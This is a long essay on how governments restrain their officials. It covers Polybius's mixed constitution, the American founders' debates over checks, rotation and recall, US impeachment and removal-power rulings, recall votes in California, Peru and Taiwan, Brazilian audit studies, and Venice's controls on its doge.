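The Greek historian Polybius, whom the Romans took to Italy as a hostage in 167 BC, compared Athens to a ship whose crew obey the captain in a storm but quarrel in fine weather over whether to sail on or anchor, until they wreck it close to shore. In book 6 of *The Histories* (1923, W. R. Paton's translation), he explained how Rome had come to rule nearly the whole world in less than fifty-three years. He gave most of the credit to its constitution, under which nobody, including the people, could do much without somebody else's consent.

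### Why good governments go bad

Polybius recognised three good forms of government, kingship, aristocracy and democracy, which decay into tyranny, oligarchy and mob-rule respectively. The decay begins when rulers inherit their power. The first kings win obedience by judging fairly, and they live much like everyone else. Their descendants inherit safety and plenty along with the throne, and decide that rulers need special clothes and food and any lover they like. The noblest of their subjects overthrow them, and the grateful people put these nobles in charge. The nobles' sons, who have never known misfortune or had to treat anyone as an equal, turn to greed, drink and rape. The people overthrow them too and, after bad kings and bad nobles, trust only themselves to govern.

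Democracy lasts as long as some people remember living under the oligarchs. By the time the founders' grandchildren grow up, rich men who cannot win office on merit are buying it with gifts to the people. The people get used to living at others' expense and follow a bold, poor leader into massacres and plunder, until they "find once more a master and monarch".

This is too neat as history. The Athenians went from tyranny to democracy within a few years, with no age of good nobles in between. Still, the cause Polybius named is plausible, and it has little to do with the knowledge gap. The heirs may be as clever as the founders, but they don't remember living under bad rulers. He compared the vice in each form of government to rust in iron or worms in timber, which destroy the material even if nothing outside harms it.

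His remedy was to combine all three forms, so that each would stop the others from going bad. He credited the Spartan lawgiver Lycurgus with working this out by reasoning, while the Romans arrived at it by trial and error after a series of disasters.

### A consul on campaign

Each year the Romans elected two consuls, who commanded the armies. The Senate, about three hundred men who normally sat for life, controlled the treasury and received foreign embassies. The people elected officials, passed laws, and decided on war and peace, and any one of their ten tribunes could veto a decision of the Senate. Polybius said that even a Roman could not tell whether the system was a monarchy, an aristocracy or a democracy, since it looked like each of them in turn.

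A Roman consul on campaign could demand troops from the allies, appoint officers and punish any man under his command. He could spend what he liked from public funds, because the treasury official who travelled with him obeyed him. His power over his soldiers was almost a king's. But only the Senate could authorise their corn, clothing and pay, so it could ruin his plans by doing nothing. When his year ran out, the Senate decided whether to replace him or let him finish the war. If he won, it could pay for a triumph, a procession displaying his victory to the city, or let people forget the victory. If he made peace, the people could reject his terms, and when he left office he had to account to them for what he had done.

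In 137 BC the Numantines, a people in Spain, trapped the army of the consul Gaius Hostilius Mancinus, and he made peace to save it. Plutarch says the treaty saved twenty thousand citizens. Rome rejected the treaty, and the people voted to hand Mancinus over in chains to the Numantines, who refused to take him. The war lasted another four years.

The Senate also had to be careful, because the people could pass a law stripping it of its powers, and it needed their approval to put anyone to death. Ordinary citizens depended on the Senate in turn. Many lived off public contracts for buildings, mines and harbours, which the Senate could ease or cancel, and senators judged important lawsuits.

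In this arrangement, the senators and voters could check a consul without knowing more about war than he did. The senators had to decide whether to keep paying for his campaign and whether he was becoming too powerful. The voters had to decide whether to accept his peace or go on fighting, and many of them would do the fighting. An Athenian jury had to work out whether a general had done his job well, but the senators and voters in Rome only had to consider whether a consul's plans were bad for them, and they were usually the best judges of that.

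The weakness is that a body guided by its own interest can block a good plan as easily as a bad one, as the senators may have done when they rejected Mancinus's treaty. And if a plan suits all three, none of them will block it, even if it harms everyone else. The people of Rome's provinces had no share in the system. In 149 BC Rome set up a permanent court to try governors who extorted money from them, but the jurors were senators, like the governors.

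### Did the Senate run Rome?

Critics of Polybius usually object that the three parts were never equal, and some of the evidence comes from Polybius himself. When he explains why Rome beat Carthage, he says the masses had gained the most influence over Carthage's decisions, while the Senate still had the most at Rome. Consuls held office for a year and then spent the rest of their lives in the Senate, so they had good reason not to offend it. The assembly that elected them grouped citizens by wealth, gave the rich far more groups than their numbers justified, and stopped counting once a majority of groups had agreed.

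The historian Fergus Millar defended Polybius in the 1980s, pointing out that ambitious Romans had to win over crowds in the Forum, the city's main square, to pass any law. Henrik Mouritsen replied in *Plebs and Politics in the Late Roman Republic* (2001) that the places where Romans met and voted could hold only a small fraction of the citizens. Most likely, the Senate usually led and the other parts of the government could sometimes stop it, which is a weaker check than Polybius described.

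Polybius did not expect Rome's mixed constitution to last. He predicted that once Rome had no rivals left, its citizens would grow extravagant and compete too fiercely for office. Politicians would flatter the people, who would then refuse to obey anyone and demand most of the power for themselves. They would call the result freedom and democracy, but it would be mob rule.

Rome's rivalries did become violent, but generals with armies ended the Republic. Polybius had assumed that a commander depends on the Senate to feed and pay his men, so the Senate could stop a consul by withholding corn. By the first century BC many soldiers looked to their own general for plunder and land, and this check no longer worked. When Sulla in 88 BC and Caesar in 49 BC turned their armies on the government in Rome, most of their men followed.

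### From balancing classes to balancing offices

Writers after Polybius admired other mixed constitutions, notably those of Venice and then Britain, where king, Lords and Commons seemed to match his three parts. John Adams, later the second American president, wrote in this tradition. In *A Defence of the Constitutions of Government of the United States of America* (1787) he argued that the rich, the well-born and the able would always gain more influence over ordinary people than was safe, and would run any chamber they shared with them. He wanted to put the most prominent of them in a separate senate, where everyone could watch them and the other branches could resist them. He called this "to all honest and useful intents, an ostracism", after the Athenian vote that sent a powerful man into exile for ten years.

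Thomas Jefferson, Adams's successor as president, took this up with him in his *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to John Adams* of 28 October 1813. He distinguished a natural aristocracy of virtue and talent from an artificial one of wealth and birth, and thought the best government was the one that did most to put natural aristocrats in office. He called the artificial aristocracy "a mischievous ingredient in government" and thought that giving it its own chamber, as Adams proposed, would only give it more power to do harm. He preferred to leave the choice to the voters, who he believed would generally pick the good and the wise. To help them, he wanted free schools in every neighbourhood, which would send their best pupils on to higher schools at public expense. He was also proud of having abolished the Virginian laws that kept great estates in one family.

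In *John Adams to Thomas Jefferson* (15 November 1813), Adams agreed that a natural aristocracy existed but did not believe that anyone could keep it separate from an artificial one. He wrote that people are born to wealth and family as arbitrarily as they are born with genius, and that beauty or a graceful manner also wins votes. Every artificial aristocracy, he argued, had grown out of a natural one. This is Polybius's point about heirs, and Jefferson had no complete answer to it, since talented people also have children and want the best for them.

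The Constitution followed neither man exactly. James Madison explained the thinking behind it in *The Federalist*, the essays that he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay wrote in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New Yorkers to ratify it. In number 57 Madison says that a constitution should aim to find wise and virtuous rulers and then take precautions to keep them virtuous while they hold power. Members of the House of Representatives face an election every two years, and they and their friends must live under the laws they pass.

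Elections were the main safeguard, but Madison did not think they were enough. In Federalist 51 he proposed that officials watch one another, each with the means and a personal motive to resist the rest: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." If Congress takes over some of the president's powers, the president himself becomes less important, so he will use his veto whether or not he is a good man. Like Polybius's senators, he needs only to notice the encroachment to resist it.

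Number 63 gives the Senate a job that does require judgement. The people, misled by interested men or carried away by some passion, will occasionally demand measures that they later regret, and a small body with six-year terms can hold out until they calm down. Athens had no such body, and Madison thought this was why it voted the same citizens "the hemlock on one day and statues on the next". He also saw that voters can only hold a representative responsible for things they are able to judge. Many policies work slowly, through a long series of measures, so a senator who serves for six years can fairly answer for the outcome, while a representative who serves for a year or two cannot. In terms of the pandering example, a longer term raises the chance that the public learns how a decision turned out before it votes.

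The American system balances offices, whereas the Roman one also balanced classes. A Roman patrician, a member of one of the old noble families, could not become a tribune. In the United States, rich and poor alike may hold any office. Madison boasted in Federalist No. 63 of "the total exclusion of the people, in their collective capacity" from government. The people would choose the officials who checked each other, but no assembly of ordinary citizens would do any of the checking.

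### The charge of aristocracy

Opponents of the Constitution, known as Anti-Federalists, thought this would hand every office to the same sort of people. Centinel, the pen name of a Philadelphia writer who was probably Samuel Bryan, predicted in October 1787 that the new government would be a permanent aristocracy. He also attacked the theory of balance itself, arguing that most people do not follow politics closely and, if power is divided among several bodies, will not be able to tell which of them is to blame when something goes wrong. He preferred a single legislature with short terms, whose members could not pass the blame to anyone. Other Anti-Federalists asked for rotation and recall.

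At New York's ratifying convention in June 1788, the merchant Melancton Smith objected that the first House would have only 65 members for the whole country. In districts that large, he said, only famous, rich or well-connected men would win, and a sensible farmer would have no chance. Smith thought this would be unfair and would also deprive the House of knowledge. In his view, the well-educated understood trade and finance, but ordinary working people knew better what a tax would do to people like themselves. On that subject, the rulers would know less than the ruled.

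He was largely right about who would win. Nicholas Carnes reports in *The Cash Ceiling* (2018) that Americans from manual, service and clerical jobs make up about half the workforce but have never held more than about 2 per cent of the seats in Congress. This does not prove that Congress ignores them, since a lawyer can represent a cleaner well if the cleaner's vote matters enough. But officials from similar backgrounds may be slow to notice a problem none of them has had.

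Camila Vergara makes a modern version of the complaint in *Systemic Corruption* (2020). By systemic corruption she means a slow drift of political power towards the rich, which can go on even while every official obeys the law, so an audit looking for individual wrongdoing would not find it. She wants to add a branch of government made up of local assemblies open to all residents, which could propose and block laws.

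John McCormick's *Machiavellian Democracy* (2011) proposes reviving the Roman tribunes. A lottery would choose 51 citizens to serve for one year, excluding the richest tenth of households and anyone who had held high office. They could veto one act of Congress, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision, call one referendum, and begin the impeachment of one official from each branch. Like the Roman tribunes, they would judge by their own interests, and because they would mostly block measures, they would need less expertise than legislators. But they would have only a year to work out which of hundreds of laws was the worst, and lobbyists would try to influence their choice. They would also leave office before anyone could see the results of their vetoes. No national government has tried this plan.

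### Parties and impeachment

Madison's scheme depends on officials caring about the power of their own office. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, two law professors, argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that officials mostly stopped doing so once national parties formed in the 1790s. A senator's career depends on the party's success, which depends heavily on the president's. Few members of Congress therefore want to obstruct a president of their own party, but obstruction can be fierce when different parties hold Congress and the presidency. If so, the strength of the Constitution's checks depends on which parties win each election. Levinson and Pildes suggested giving powers directly to the opposition party, as Germany does by letting a quarter of the members of its parliament demand an investigation.

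A vote in November 2026 fits their account closely. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman who often clashes with President Donald Trump, brought eight articles of impeachment against the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. They accused him, among other things, of conducting military operations that Congress had not authorised. Sledge and Turse (2026), in *Hegseth Survives Impeachment Attempt*, report that House Republicans voted together to set the charges aside. Popli (2026), in *House Republicans Block Hegseth Impeachment, but Democrats Could Revive Effort in 2027*, gives the count as 211 to 204. The Democrats had won both chambers a week earlier and take control in January, so the House may treat the same charges differently within months.

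Party interest can also restrain the opposition. In September some Democrats helped the House stop an attempt to impeach Trump. Solender (2026) reports in *House quashes another Trump impeachment push with Dem help* that some in the party complained privately that the vote distracted from the party's message.

The House has impeached 21 people since 1797, one of them (Trump) twice. Conviction takes two-thirds of the Senate. The U.S. House of Representatives' *List of Individuals Impeached by the House of Representatives* records the outcomes:

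| Office | Impeachments | Convicted | Resigned before a verdict | Acquitted or dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 15 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Presidents | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Cabinet members | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Senators | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

William Belknap resigned as secretary of war just before the House voted to impeach him. By Hansen's count, Athens impeached more generals in 77 years than the United States has impeached officials of all kinds in 229 years.

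The judges were easier to convict partly because senators have little to lose by removing someone who does not lead a party. The charges were also easy to understand, and included drunkenness on the bench, tax evasion, perjury, taking bribes and, in 1862, joining the Confederate rebellion. As in Athens, people without special knowledge could judge dishonesty, but the Senate has never removed anyone for governing badly.

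The table does not show all the effects of impeachment. Richard Nixon resigned as president in 1974, before the full House had voted. A tape had proved that he tried to obstruct the investigation of the Watergate burglary, and leading Republicans had told him that he would lose a trial in the Senate. His party abandoned him once the evidence was public and easy to follow. In 2021, after a crowd of Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol, seven Republican senators voted to convict him, but the 57 votes to convict were ten too few.

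### Who may dismiss an expert

The House impeached President Andrew Johnson in 1868 because he had defied a law protecting his secretary of war from dismissal. Congress has kept trying to limit whom presidents can dismiss, particularly on commissions of experts. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, has five members with seven-year terms, and by law the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed its two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The only reason he gave them was that their service did not fit his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued.

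In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the commissioners' protection from being fired without cause and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had upheld it. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the commission uses executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president alone. He argued that commissioners must answer to the president so that the president can answer to the people, who will then know whom to blame "and whom to fire". Centinel had made a similar argument that divided power leaves people unsure whom to blame, though he would have opposed putting one man in charge. Roberts also denied that protecting officials from the president produces neutral government by experts, and said it often just makes them more dependent on Congress.

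Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, backed up that last point with the history of William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case. Humphrey was a former congressman with ties to the timber industry who seems to have owed his post more to party loyalty than to expertise. But Gorsuch worried about the consequences. Congress gave these commissions power to write rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it believed presidents could not control them. Now that presidents can control them, Congress would probably need two-thirds of both chambers to take the powers back over a veto.

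Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, argued that Congress had weighed accountability against other goods, such as fairness, stability and expertise. Congress set long terms to give commissioners time to learn the job, and a rule requiring members from both parties means little if the president can dismiss everyone from the other party.

The ruling gives commissioners a strong reason to pander to the president. It makes responsibility clearer on paper, but each voter has only one vote to judge the president's wars, the economy and the roughly 80 laws that the trade commission enforces. A second-term president will not face the voters again, and the Senate has never convicted a president. Protecting commissioners from removal had the opposite problem, since a bad one could stay for years. On balance, the ruling removes a check that worked in ordinary times and relies on elections and impeachment,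 which seldom affect decisions of this kind.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. The Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates, is an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court upheld its governors' protection from removal because of the bank's distinct history. That reasoning protects the country's most prominent experts but not the members of a nuclear safety commission, which needs expertise just as much.

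Congress could still require that a commission have a minimum number of members, or that a large majority of them agree, before it acts. If a five-member commission needed four votes and no party could hold more than three seats, the president's appointees would have to persuade at least one member from outside his party. But a president could then prevent the commission from acting by dismissing two members.

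## Rotation in office and recall: from Sparta to Taiwan

Sparta let nobody serve as admiral twice. In 407 BC, late in its war with Athens, it gave the post to Lysander, who persuaded the Persian prince Cyrus to pay for rowers and then beat the Athenian fleet at Notium. When his year ran out, Sparta replaced him with Callicratidas. According to Harris, Lysander's friends complained that it made no sense to replace a successful commander with a novice the men did not know. Lysander gave the unspent Persian money back to Cyrus, so his successor had to ask for it again. In 406 Callicratidas died and Sparta lost more than seventy ships at Arginusae, the battle after which Athens executed its own generals.

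Sparta's allies and Cyrus then asked for Lysander back. Xenophon records that the Spartans appointed Aracus as admiral and Lysander as his vice-admiral, but gave Lysander command of the ships. Plutarch explains in *Life of Lysander* that they wanted to please the allies without breaking the law. In 405 Lysander captured almost the entire Athenian fleet at Aegospotami, which decided the war.

The Spartans had to decide only whether Lysander had held the post before, not whether he was a good admiral or a dangerous man. Harris calls the evasion shrewd, because Sparta got its best commander and still kept a law that guarded against tyranny. That is harder to accept because Sparta had bent its rule for the man it most needed to restrain. Lysander went on to put his own supporters in charge of many of the cities he took from Athens, and according to Plutarch he planned to open the Spartan kingship,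 which two families held by birth, to men like himself.

Recall requires more of the people than rotation does, because they must decide whether an official should go, as the Athenian Assembly regularly did with its generals. But they do not have to prove a charge or even agree on a reason.

### The argument over American senators

The United States began with both rotation and recall. Under the Articles of Confederation, its first constitution, each state legislature appointed its delegates to Congress every year and could recall them at any time, and nobody could serve for more than three years in any six. The Constitution of 1787 dropped both. It gave senators, whom the state legislatures also chose, six-year terms with no limit on reappointment.

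The Anti-Federalists wanted the old rules back for senators. One of them, writing as Brutus, thought senators would in practice serve for life (*Brutus, no. 16*, April 1788). A senator's friends would owe him favours, and legislators would come to think it insulting not to re-elect him. Brutus wrote that everybody knew how hard it was to remove a man who had been in office a long time, and that people rarely did it for "want of competent ability". A term limit avoids this difficulty because nobody has to judge the senator incompetent.

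In June 1788 Gilbert Livingston proposed to New York's ratifying convention that nobody should be a senator for more than six years in any twelve, and that state legislatures should be able to recall senators. In the *Debate in New York Ratifying Convention*, John Lansing admitted that no state had ever recalled a delegate under the Articles, but he thought the power had "operated effectually, though silently". His opponents feared that recall would make senators pander to state legislators. Robert R. Livingston said that a state would recall any senator who accepted a sacrifice for the good of the whole country, because the state would feel the sacrifice and not see the reason for it. Alexander Hamilton asked whether, if the nation needed a salt tax, the New England states should be able to defeat it by recalling the senators who voted for it.

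Melancton Smith, the New York merchant who had objected to the size of the House, predicted by contrast that the power of recall "would not be exercised as often as it ought". He argued in his speech of 25 June, published as *Melancton Smith Speech*, that a senator with an established influence would keep his seat unless his conduct was notoriously wicked. Smith therefore put more faith in rotation. Senators who went home would have to explain themselves to their neighbours. If more people had a chance of high office, more would also take the trouble to learn about government, which would narrow the knowledge gap between rulers and ruled.

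Robert R. Livingston called rotation "an absurd species of ostracism" that drove out experienced men. Hamilton had already made the fuller case against it in *Federalist, no. 72*, an essay on the presidency. He argued that people work harder for a reward they can still win, and that a president who must leave on a fixed date has no reason to begin a long project that somebody else will finish. A greedy president in that position will steal what he can in the time he has. One who hopes for another term may make do with his salary for fear of losing it: "His avarice might be a guard upon his avarice." Rotation would also throw away a president's experience just as he had gained it, perhaps in the middle of a war.

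New York ratified the Constitution and recommended Gilbert Livingston's amendment, which Congress ignored. Presidents have been limited to two elected terms since 1951, after Franklin Roosevelt had won four elections.

### Trustees and delegates

Recall also raises the question of whether voters are entitled to punish a representative for disagreeing with them on a matter that he has studied and they have not. When Bristol elected Edmund Burke to the British Parliament in 1774, another of the city's members had just said that voters could give their representatives binding instructions. In his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, Burke told voters that he owed them his judgement as well as his hard work, and that he would betray them if he sacrificed that judgement to please them. He asked what sense it made for one group to decide a question while another group, three hundred miles away,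 heard the arguments. Nicias had made much the same complaint about Athenian juries.

Burke kept his word and supported freer trade with Ireland and relief for Catholics, both unpopular in Bristol. According to the editor's note to *Mr. Edmund Burke's Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, he obviously could not win again in 1780, so he withdrew and accepted a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham. He could be this independent of his voters because an aristocrat could give him another seat.

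The opposite model is the Paris Commune, the city government that Parisian radicals elected in March 1871 after France lost a war to Prussia. Marx praised it in *The Civil War in France* because voters could dismiss council members at short notice, and the council could dismiss policemen and other officials. All of them earned a workman's wage, which gave them less reason to hold on to office, as poverty did for Plato's guardians. The Commune also sketched a national assembly whose delegates would carry formal instructions from their districts and lose their seats if they ignored them. Marx thought voters would then act like an employer, generally putting the right man in the right job and quickly correcting mistakes.

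The French army crushed the Commune after 72 days, and although the Bolsheviks later wrote the recall of deputies into Soviet law, nobody has tested Marx's scheme fairly. Bound delegates are easy to judge, since anyone can compare an instruction with a vote. But the district has to know what to do about a question when it writes the instruction, and the delegate cannot act on anything he learns afterwards. The employer to whom Marx compares voters is also better placed than they are, because he sees the work every day and knows what he wanted made. Binding instructions would suit a delegate voting on rents in his own district, but would work badly for one negotiating a peace.

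### Recalling governors and mayors

Recall came into wide use in American states in the early twentieth century. Zacks (2012), in *Recalling Governors*, lists 19 states that allow voters to recall a governor. Seven of them require specific grounds, usually some kind of misconduct, but in many of the others any registered voter can start a petition for any reason. Only four governors have ever faced the vote:

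| Year | Governor | Main complaint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | Lynn Frazier, North Dakota | State-owned industries | Removed |
| 2003 | Gray Davis, California | Power cuts and recession | Removed |
| 2012 | Scott Walker, Wisconsin | Curbs on public-sector unions | Kept |
| 2021 | Gavin Newsom, California | Handling of the pandemic | Kept |

None of these was simply a judgment of incompetence. Frazier's party had set up a state bank and a state flour mill. The voters removed him but on the same day rejected proposals to dismantle the industries. Within two years he was a United States senator, as Sunday Magazine's *Gov. Frazier's Own Story of the Non Partisan League* recounts, and he stayed in the Senate until 1941.

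Davis comes closest. Californians could see that the power kept failing but could not easily see why, and much of the blame lay with a deregulation law that Davis's predecessor had signed and with energy traders who had rigged the market. On the same ballot, voters chose his replacement from 135 candidates, including the film star Arnold Schwarzenegger, who won. The political scientist Kim Nalder, interviewed in *Schwarzenegger became governor through a recall. Democrats want to change the process* (Wolffe, 2026), doubts that the recall would have happened without "any fun alternatives", because people were not that upset with Davis himself.

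In Wisconsin, Walker's opponents gathered 900,938 valid signatures when they needed 540,208. Voters knew what he had done to the unions, and the vote was about whether they approved. In exit polls, 60 per cent of voters said that recall was proper only for official misconduct, which probably helped him. The petition against Newsom began before the pandemic and was one of seven against him. Californians have started at least one recall petition against every governor they have elected since 1968.

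If a recall can hand an office to the other party, that party has a reason to demand one however well the official is doing. Under California's old rules, a governor could lose office with 49 per cent voting to keep him, and be replaced by someone who won 20 per cent. The vote on recalling Governor Newsom cost the public about $200 million, and 62 per cent voted to keep him. In November 2026, about 52 per cent of California voters approved a plan to decide first whether to remove an official and only later who should take over (Wolffe, 2026, *California voters overhaul recall elections, pass Democratic-backed Prop. 5*). Idaho, Kansas and Washington go further and require the successor to come from the same party as the official removed (National Conference of State Legislatures, 2021), so opponents can still get rid of a bad governor but cannot take his place.

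A recall is often unnecessary in cases of gross misconduct. Arizona's governor Evan Mecham would have faced a recall election in 1988, but the legislature impeached and removed him first (Michigan Public, 2021).

Peru has used recall more than any other country. The political scientist Yanina Welp found in 2016 that more than 5,000 elected officials in 747 municipalities had faced recall votes between 1997 and 2013. Losing candidates were often behind the petitions. If voters removed more than a third of a council, the town held a new election, so a candidate who had narrowly lost could get a second chance within two or three years. In 2013 the voters of Lima kept their mayor, Susana Villarán, but removed many of her party's councillors. She admitted in 2019 that two Brazilian construction companies with interests in the city had helped pay for her campaign against the recall. Peru abolished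 the new elections in 2015, and recall votes then became much rarer, which suggests that many of the earlier ones had been attempts to win the seat.

### Taiwan's mass recall

In January 2024 Lai Ching-te of the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) won Taiwan's presidency, but his party lost its majority in the legislature. According to the Taipei Times (2025), the opposition Kuomintang (KMT) and its smaller ally held 62 seats to the DPP's 51. Activists then collected enough signatures to force recall votes on 31 KMT legislators. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the aim as flipping the legislature, which the DPP could have done by winning six of the vacated seats. DW calculated that removing 12 KMT legislators would have given the DPP temporary control even before any by-election.

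The campaigners accused the KMT of selling out Taiwan to China and refusing to support defence spending. The KMT replied that the recall was malicious and showed no respect for the last election, according to The Standard's *Taiwan move to recall opposition lawmakers fails*. Neither side argued about how well any particular legislator had done the job.

To remove a legislator, the votes in favour had to outnumber those against and also exceed a quarter of all registered voters in the district. On 26 July 2025 all 24 legislators in the first group survived. The Taipei Times (2025) reported on the night that the votes in favour had reached a quarter of registered voters in only six of the 24 recalls, and that in all six more people had voted no. The other seven legislators survived on 23 August, so all 31 kept their seats (TVB News, *Taiwanese opposition survives another recall vote*, 2025).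 The KMT had tried to recall DPP legislators in return but had failed to force a single vote.

The Global Taiwan Institute (2025) describes the July votes as a contest between civil society activists and the KMT's ability to turn out its supporters locally. Voters needed to know very little because they could vote by party label, so the results gave little information about the 31 individuals. Hsinchu's mayor, whom the government had suspended over a corruption case, faced a recall on the same day and survived too. Taiwanese voters can use recall to judge one person, as Kaohsiung's did in 2020 when they removed their mayor, Han Kuo-yu, who had begun a run for president within months of taking office. By 2024 he was a KMT legislator and speaker of the chamber that the activists later tried to flip.

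The American, Peruvian and Taiwanese votes support Smith's prediction that people seldom recall an official for lack of ability. They do not show whether the power of recall works silently, as Lansing claimed, because nobody can count the bad decisions that officials avoided for fear of a petition.

### The last term

Hamilton's claim about greed is easier to test, and Brazil provides unusually good evidence. Since 2003 its federal government has chosen municipalities to audit by public lottery. Auditors spend a week or more in each one, checking the accounts, inspecting building sites and talking to residents. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2011) used the audit reports from nearly 500 municipalities to work out the share of federal money lost to rigged tenders, false invoices and theft. Brazilian mayors may serve at most two consecutive terms, and those who could run again misappropriated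 27 per cent less than those in their last term.

Second-term mayors could also have stolen more just because they had longer to learn how. So Ferraz and Finan compared them with first-term mayors who had similar political experience, and the gap in corruption remained. It was wider where people had less access to information and where judges were less likely to punish corruption. Term limits therefore do less harm where courts are strong, because judges can still punish a mayor who no longer needs votes.

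The economic records of American governors show the same pattern. James Alt, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Shanna Rose (2011) used differences between states' term limits to separate the effect of being able to run again from the effect of time in office. Among governors who had served equally long, those who could run again had higher growth, lower taxes and cheaper state borrowing than those who could not, which supports Hamilton's argument about motive. Among governors with the same prospects of re-election, those in later terms did better than those in their first, either because they had learned the job, as Hamilton argued, or because voters had already removed the worst.

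Term limits on legislators have had a different drawback. Twenty-one states adopted them in the early 1990s. John Carey, Richard Niemi, Lynda Powell and Gary Moncrief surveyed legislators in all 50 states in 2002 and found that the limits had hardly changed what kind of people won office, which would have disappointed Smith. But governors and their officials had gained influence, while party leaders and committee chairs had lost it. Thad Kousser found in a 2005 book that legislatures with term limits made fewer changes to governors' budgets. New members also rely on longer-serving staff and lobbyists, though the studies agree less about lobbyists, some of whom lost relationships they had spent twenty years building. Voters can't remove lobbyists or budget officials, so any power that moved to them became harder for voters to check.

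The same survey found that legislators under term limits paid less attention to their own districts and more to the state as a whole and to their consciences. Carey and his colleagues called this a "Burkean shift". The pandering example gives us reason to expect it, since these officials no longer need the voters. Whether the shift is good depends on the official. Burke would have used his last term to govern as he thought best, while the Brazilian mayors often used theirs to benefit themselves at the town's expense.

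None of these studies measures the risk Sparta feared, that a ruler would become impossible to remove. That may happen to an official who can stand for re-election indefinitely, even if he steals less each year, and a sample of mayors who all leave after eight years cannot show how often it would.

### Audits that reach the voters

The hope of re-election restrains a mayor only if voters find out what he has done. In an earlier article, from 2008, Ferraz and Finan looked at whether the audits helped voters do so. The government published its findings online and sent them to the media. A lottery set the order of the audits, so chance decided whether a town's report came out before or after the municipal elections of October 2004. Among 373 municipalities whose mayors could run again, Ferraz and Finan compared towns where auditors found the same amount of corruption, so the main remaining difference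 was whether voters could have heard about it before the election.

On average, publication hardly changed a mayor's chance of re-election. What mattered was the content of the report and whether the town had a radio station to broadcast it:

| Auditors' finding | Effect of publishing before the election on the chance of re-election |
|---|---|
| Two corrupt violations, all towns | Down 7 percentage points |
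| Two corrupt violations, town with a local radio station | Down 11 points |
| No corruption, town with a local radio station | Up 17 points |

Voters seem to have assumed that their mayor stole a little, and they punished those who turned out to be worse than that and rewarded those who turned out to be better. They did not have to read accounts or understand procurement law, because the auditors did that for them and radio stations explained the findings in ordinary words. The lottery also helped prevent misuse of the audits, because no minister could choose to investigate only his enemies' towns.

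Such results have been hard to repeat with weaker publicity. In 2016 Taylor Boas, Daniel Hidalgo and Marcus André Melo had leaflets delivered to voters in the Brazilian state of Pernambuco, telling them whether the state's audit court had approved or rejected their mayor's accounts. The leaflets made no difference to how people voted, although people in the same survey said they would punish a corrupt mayor. Coordinated trials of similar design in several other countries also found no effect on average. A leaflet reaches one household shortly before the vote, whereas a radio report reaches the whole town, including the mayor's rivals, who can repeat it for months.

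Voters may not be the main reason the audits worked. Eric Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) found that towns that had already been audited once had 8 per cent less corruption in their next audit, and attributed most of the fall to mayors' fear of punishments other than losing an election, such as prosecution. The auditors were looking for dishonesty, so a mayor who honestly spent the whole health budget on a clinic in the wrong place might have gained votes when the radio announced their report.

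## Venice: how a ruling class restrained its own members

Unlike Brazilian mayors, who could lose office if voters heard a bad audit report on the radio, the nobles who governed Venice from about 1300 until 1797 could be removed only by their own class. They feared one another, and they investigated, banished and occasionally beheaded their colleagues. In those five centuries no leader of Venice managed to make himself a prince, as leaders did in Milan and Florence.

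### How the class closed

Venice's head of state, the doge, normally held office for life. Early doges ruled almost as monarchs, and several passed the post to their sons. Puga and Trefler (2014), in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, explain how trade ended this. Many merchants grew rich after the sea lanes to the eastern Mediterranean reopened in the 960s, and they wanted a say in government. In 1032 a silk merchant became doge, and from then on doges could not appoint their successors. In 1172 a mob killed a doge whose fleet had failed against Constantinople, and the leading merchants set up an assembly, the Great Council, which gradually took control of the doge's election and powers.

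Trade kept making new men rich, partly through a contract called the *colleganza*. An investor in Venice put up the money, and a traveller took the goods abroad, usually for a quarter of the profit. The investor bore any loss, so a man with no capital could make a fortune. Puga and Trefler traced which families held seats in the Great Council between 1261 and 1296. Of the 162 families with seats at the start, 47 had none by the end, while 50 new families had come in, most of them engaged in long-distance trade.

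The older families wanted to stop losing seats. After four failed motions, the Great Council voted in February 1297 that anyone who had sat in the past four years could stay if 12 members of a 40-man council, which the older families controlled, approved him. It was much harder for outsiders to get in. By 1323 only men whose fathers and grandfathers had been members could join. Historians call this process the *Serrata*, or closure, though the Great Council more than doubled in size during this period, to about 950 men. Its leaders let in families that might otherwise have organised a revolt. Of the 257 families with seats in 1323, 107 had held none just before the closure.

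Some of those left out fought back. In 1300 a commoner named Boccono and eleven companions forced their way into the council chamber, and the government executed them that night. In 1310 a group of nobles led an armed rising, which failed partly because a storm separated its two columns. Historians disagree about whether the nobles were protesting against the closure or pursuing a clan feud.

### Keeping the doge in his place

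A new doge swore an oath, the *promissione*, that listed what he could not do. Whenever a doge died, officials called correctors revised the oath before his successor took it, and it kept getting stricter. Da Mosto (1937) lists many of the rules in *Doge*, part of a guide to the Venetian state archive. The doge could not accept gifts or own estates abroad, and he needed permission to leave the city. He could not open state letters or officially receive an ambassador unless his councillors were present. The Great Council elected these six ducal councillors. The doge's relatives could not accept gifts or church posts either.

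From 1501 a board of inquisitors also investigated whether each dead doge had kept his oath. It was too late to punish him, but the enquiry could embarrass his family, and the correctors could use its findings when they rewrote the oath. Because a doge served for life, his death was Venice's only chance to hold the kind of audit that Athens held every year.

The doge still had a good deal of influence. He presided over all the councils, could propose any law in any of them, and stayed in office while most other officials rotated. Many of those officials served for a year or less and then had to wait a fixed period before holding the same post again. State attorneys, the *avogadori di comun*, could prosecute officials who broke the law and suspend council decisions.

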